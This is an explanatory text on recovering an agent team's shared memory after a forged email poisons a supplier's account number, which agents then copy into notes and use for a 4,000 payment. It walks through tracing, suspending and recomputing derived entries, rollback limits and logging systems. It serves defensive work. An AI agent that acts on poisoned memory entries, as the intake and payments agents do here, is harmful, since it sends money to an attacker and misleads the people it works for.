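Suppose the team's rules for writing fail and a forged email changes a supplier's account. The log contains these records:

| Record | Event | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The clerk sets the account to 9020 | A phone call to the supplier |
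| 52 | The intake agent sets the account to 7733 | The forged email |
| 53 | The research agent writes a summary: "Pay 7733. Delivery takes ten days." | Record 52 and the contract |
| 54 | The payments agent writes a note: "Order by 12 June for delivery on 22 June." | Record 53 |
| 55 | The payments agent sends 4,000 to 7733 for order 812 | Record 52 |

When the supplier reports that the money has not arrived, the team can repair the store in five steps.

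1. Stop further damage. The clerk puts payments to the supplier on hold and blocks the intake agent from writing.
2. Trace the derived entries. Following the links forward from record 52 leads to both notes and the payment.
3. Suspend the false entry and both notes. Agents can no longer read them, so nobody can copy 7733 into a new note during the repair.
4. Restore the last supported value. This is the latest number whose evidence still stands, which may not be the one just before the false entry, since an attacker may have written twice. Here it is 9020. The clerk confirms that it is still current, and the store adds it as a new record so that every replica treats it as newer than 7733.
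5. Recompute the notes in order. The research agent rewrites its summary from the restored number and the contract, then the payments agent rewrites its note from the new summary.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) uses the same order, withdrawing everything derived from a bad entry before it republishes any replacement. Since recomputing costs money, it chooses which entries to bring back by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i x_i - \lambda \sum_i c_i x_i,$$

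where $x_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ returns and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the entry's value and $c_i$ is the cost of repairing it. An entry can return only if the entries it depends on are also available. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 repairs everything possible, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves everything withdrawn.

Another way to save work is to stop recomputing further entries when a recomputed entry comes out the same, one of the policies compared in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026). The order date in record 54 does not depend on the account number, so entries based only on that date need no recomputation. The team should compare the facts in the old and new notes, because a model may word the same facts differently. Another of the paper's policies keeps any derived entry that has at least one unaffected source. That would be a mistake here, because the research agent's summary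 also cites the contract, so it would stay in use with the thief's number in it.

### The payment

The team cannot undo the payment by changing its memory. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise notes that restoring a saved state cannot retract an email an agent has already sent. The clerk should ask the bank to recall the money, but the bank may not be able to.

The store must also keep the record of the payment. The supplier does not use account 7733, but the team did send 4,000 to it. If the budget was 10,000, it is now 6,000, and it falls to 2,000 when the team pays the real supplier. If the bank recovers the stolen money, the team adds 4,000 back. Restoring the whole store to its state before the forged email would erase everyone's later work and reset the recorded budget to 10,000, which is 4,000 more than the team has.

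Restoring an agent can cause a second payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that is restored to a point before a transfer and retries it with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. The team's software should assign one reference number to the replacement payment, save it outside the state that is restored with the agent, and use it for every retry.

### Recovering from a log

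An append-only log makes this repair possible because it keeps 9020, its evidence, and the links to the notes and the payment even after 7733 has replaced 9020. A log that also records actions before they happen helps after a crash. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which an agent logs each intended action, waits for any required approval, acts, and then logs the result.

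In one test, an agent had to calculate checksums (short codes that reveal changes to files) for about 2,000 folders. It ran so slowly that the researchers stopped it partway through. A recovery agent read the log to learn what the first agent had been doing, then checked the output file and found that 1,184 folders were finished. It replaced the slow code and completed the remaining 816 in 0.36 seconds, after about half a minute of investigation.

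The log alone could not show how far the first agent had got, because it had stopped in the middle of an action. If the log records an intention to pay but no result, the money may or may not have gone out. The payments agent must ask the bank about that payment's reference before it tries again. Repeating a checksum is harmless, so the test does not show how well the method handles payments. Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that a model-led recovery cannot guarantee a clean result.

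A permanent log still contains 7733, so agents should read only a current view that leaves out withdrawn records. Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can change conflicts with requests to delete personal data.

### Links missing from the record

Suppose the research agent had written its summary without recording that it used the false account entry. The trace would find the payment but neither note, and the summary would still give 7733 as the account to pay. MEMOREPAIR's guarantee that agents will not read affected entries holds only if the record of dependencies is complete. Ding and colleagues point out that summaries often break this condition, because combining many entries into one can destroy the links a repair would follow.

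The team can search the store for "7733", but this would miss a note that reads only "the supplier has changed banks". It would be safer to suspend everything the affected agents wrote after the forged email arrived, then restore entries as someone checks them. This would take longer and temporarily remove sound notes, such as a warning about a bankrupt supplier.

Only 27 of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any way to roll back a change, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or how much overhead it adds. The purchasing team can measure this itself by running a repair after each injected fault. It should count the affected entries the repair missed, the sound entries it withdrew and any payments it repeated, and record how long the team worked without the suspended entries.
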